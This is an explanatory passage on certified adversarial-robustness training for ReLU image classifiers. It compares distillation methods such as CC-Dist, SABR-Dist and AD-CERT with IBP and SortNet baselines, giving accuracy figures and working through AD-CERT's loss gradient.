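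With distillation, SABR and CC-IBP give almost the same results at 2/255 and on TinyImageNet. In those settings, the teacher matters more than the choice between SABR's small box and CC-IBP's mixture of logit differences. At 8/255, CC-Dist's standard accuracy is 2.0 points higher than SABR-Dist's.

De Palma describes CC-Dist as the new state of the art for certified training of ReLU networks. Its students still have lower standard accuracy than their teachers, by 6.7 points at 2/255 and 23.0 points at 8/255 in the runs he compared directly. Distilling from an ordinarily trained teacher gave worse results than distilling from a robust one.

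At 8/255, CC-Dist has about the same certified accuracy as the IBP network that Shi and colleagues published in 2021. CC-Dist averages 35.05%, and the IBP network certifies 35.30% with MN-BAB. Standard accuracy has improved, from 48.94% to 55.18%. SortNet, from 2022, remains well ahead of both in certified accuracy, at 40.39%. De Palma suspects that ReLU networks have fundamental limitations in this setting and suggests trying distillation on networks like SortNet.

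In June 2026, *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* introduced AD-CERT, which distils the teacher's class probabilities instead of its features. It has the same structure as MTL-IBP but a different adversarial loss, which measures how far the student's probabilities at the attacked point are from the teacher's probabilities on the unperturbed image. AD-CERT does not use a small box, and the teacher does not affect the interval bounds.

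For each class, the gradient of the adversarial loss with respect to the student's logit is the student's probability minus the teacher's. If the student gives the true class a probability of 0.6 at the attacked point and the teacher gives it 0.8 on the clean image, the gradient is −0.2. Ordinary adversarial training, which aims for a probability of 1, would give −0.4. Once the student reaches 0.8, the adversarial term no longer raises this logit. Because the target is no longer the true label, the adversarial term is no longer a lower bound on the worst-case loss.

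AD-CERT's developers report state-of-the-art certified accuracy on several benchmarks. In a common set-up, they found that distilling probabilities gave up to 5.40 points more certified accuracy than distilling features. By comparison, De Palma gained at most 1.2 points from feature distillation. The feature-based method probably performed worse in the AD-CERT developers' set-up than in De Palma's, so the 5.40 points do not reliably measure how far AD-CERT is ahead of CC-Dist or SABR-Dist.
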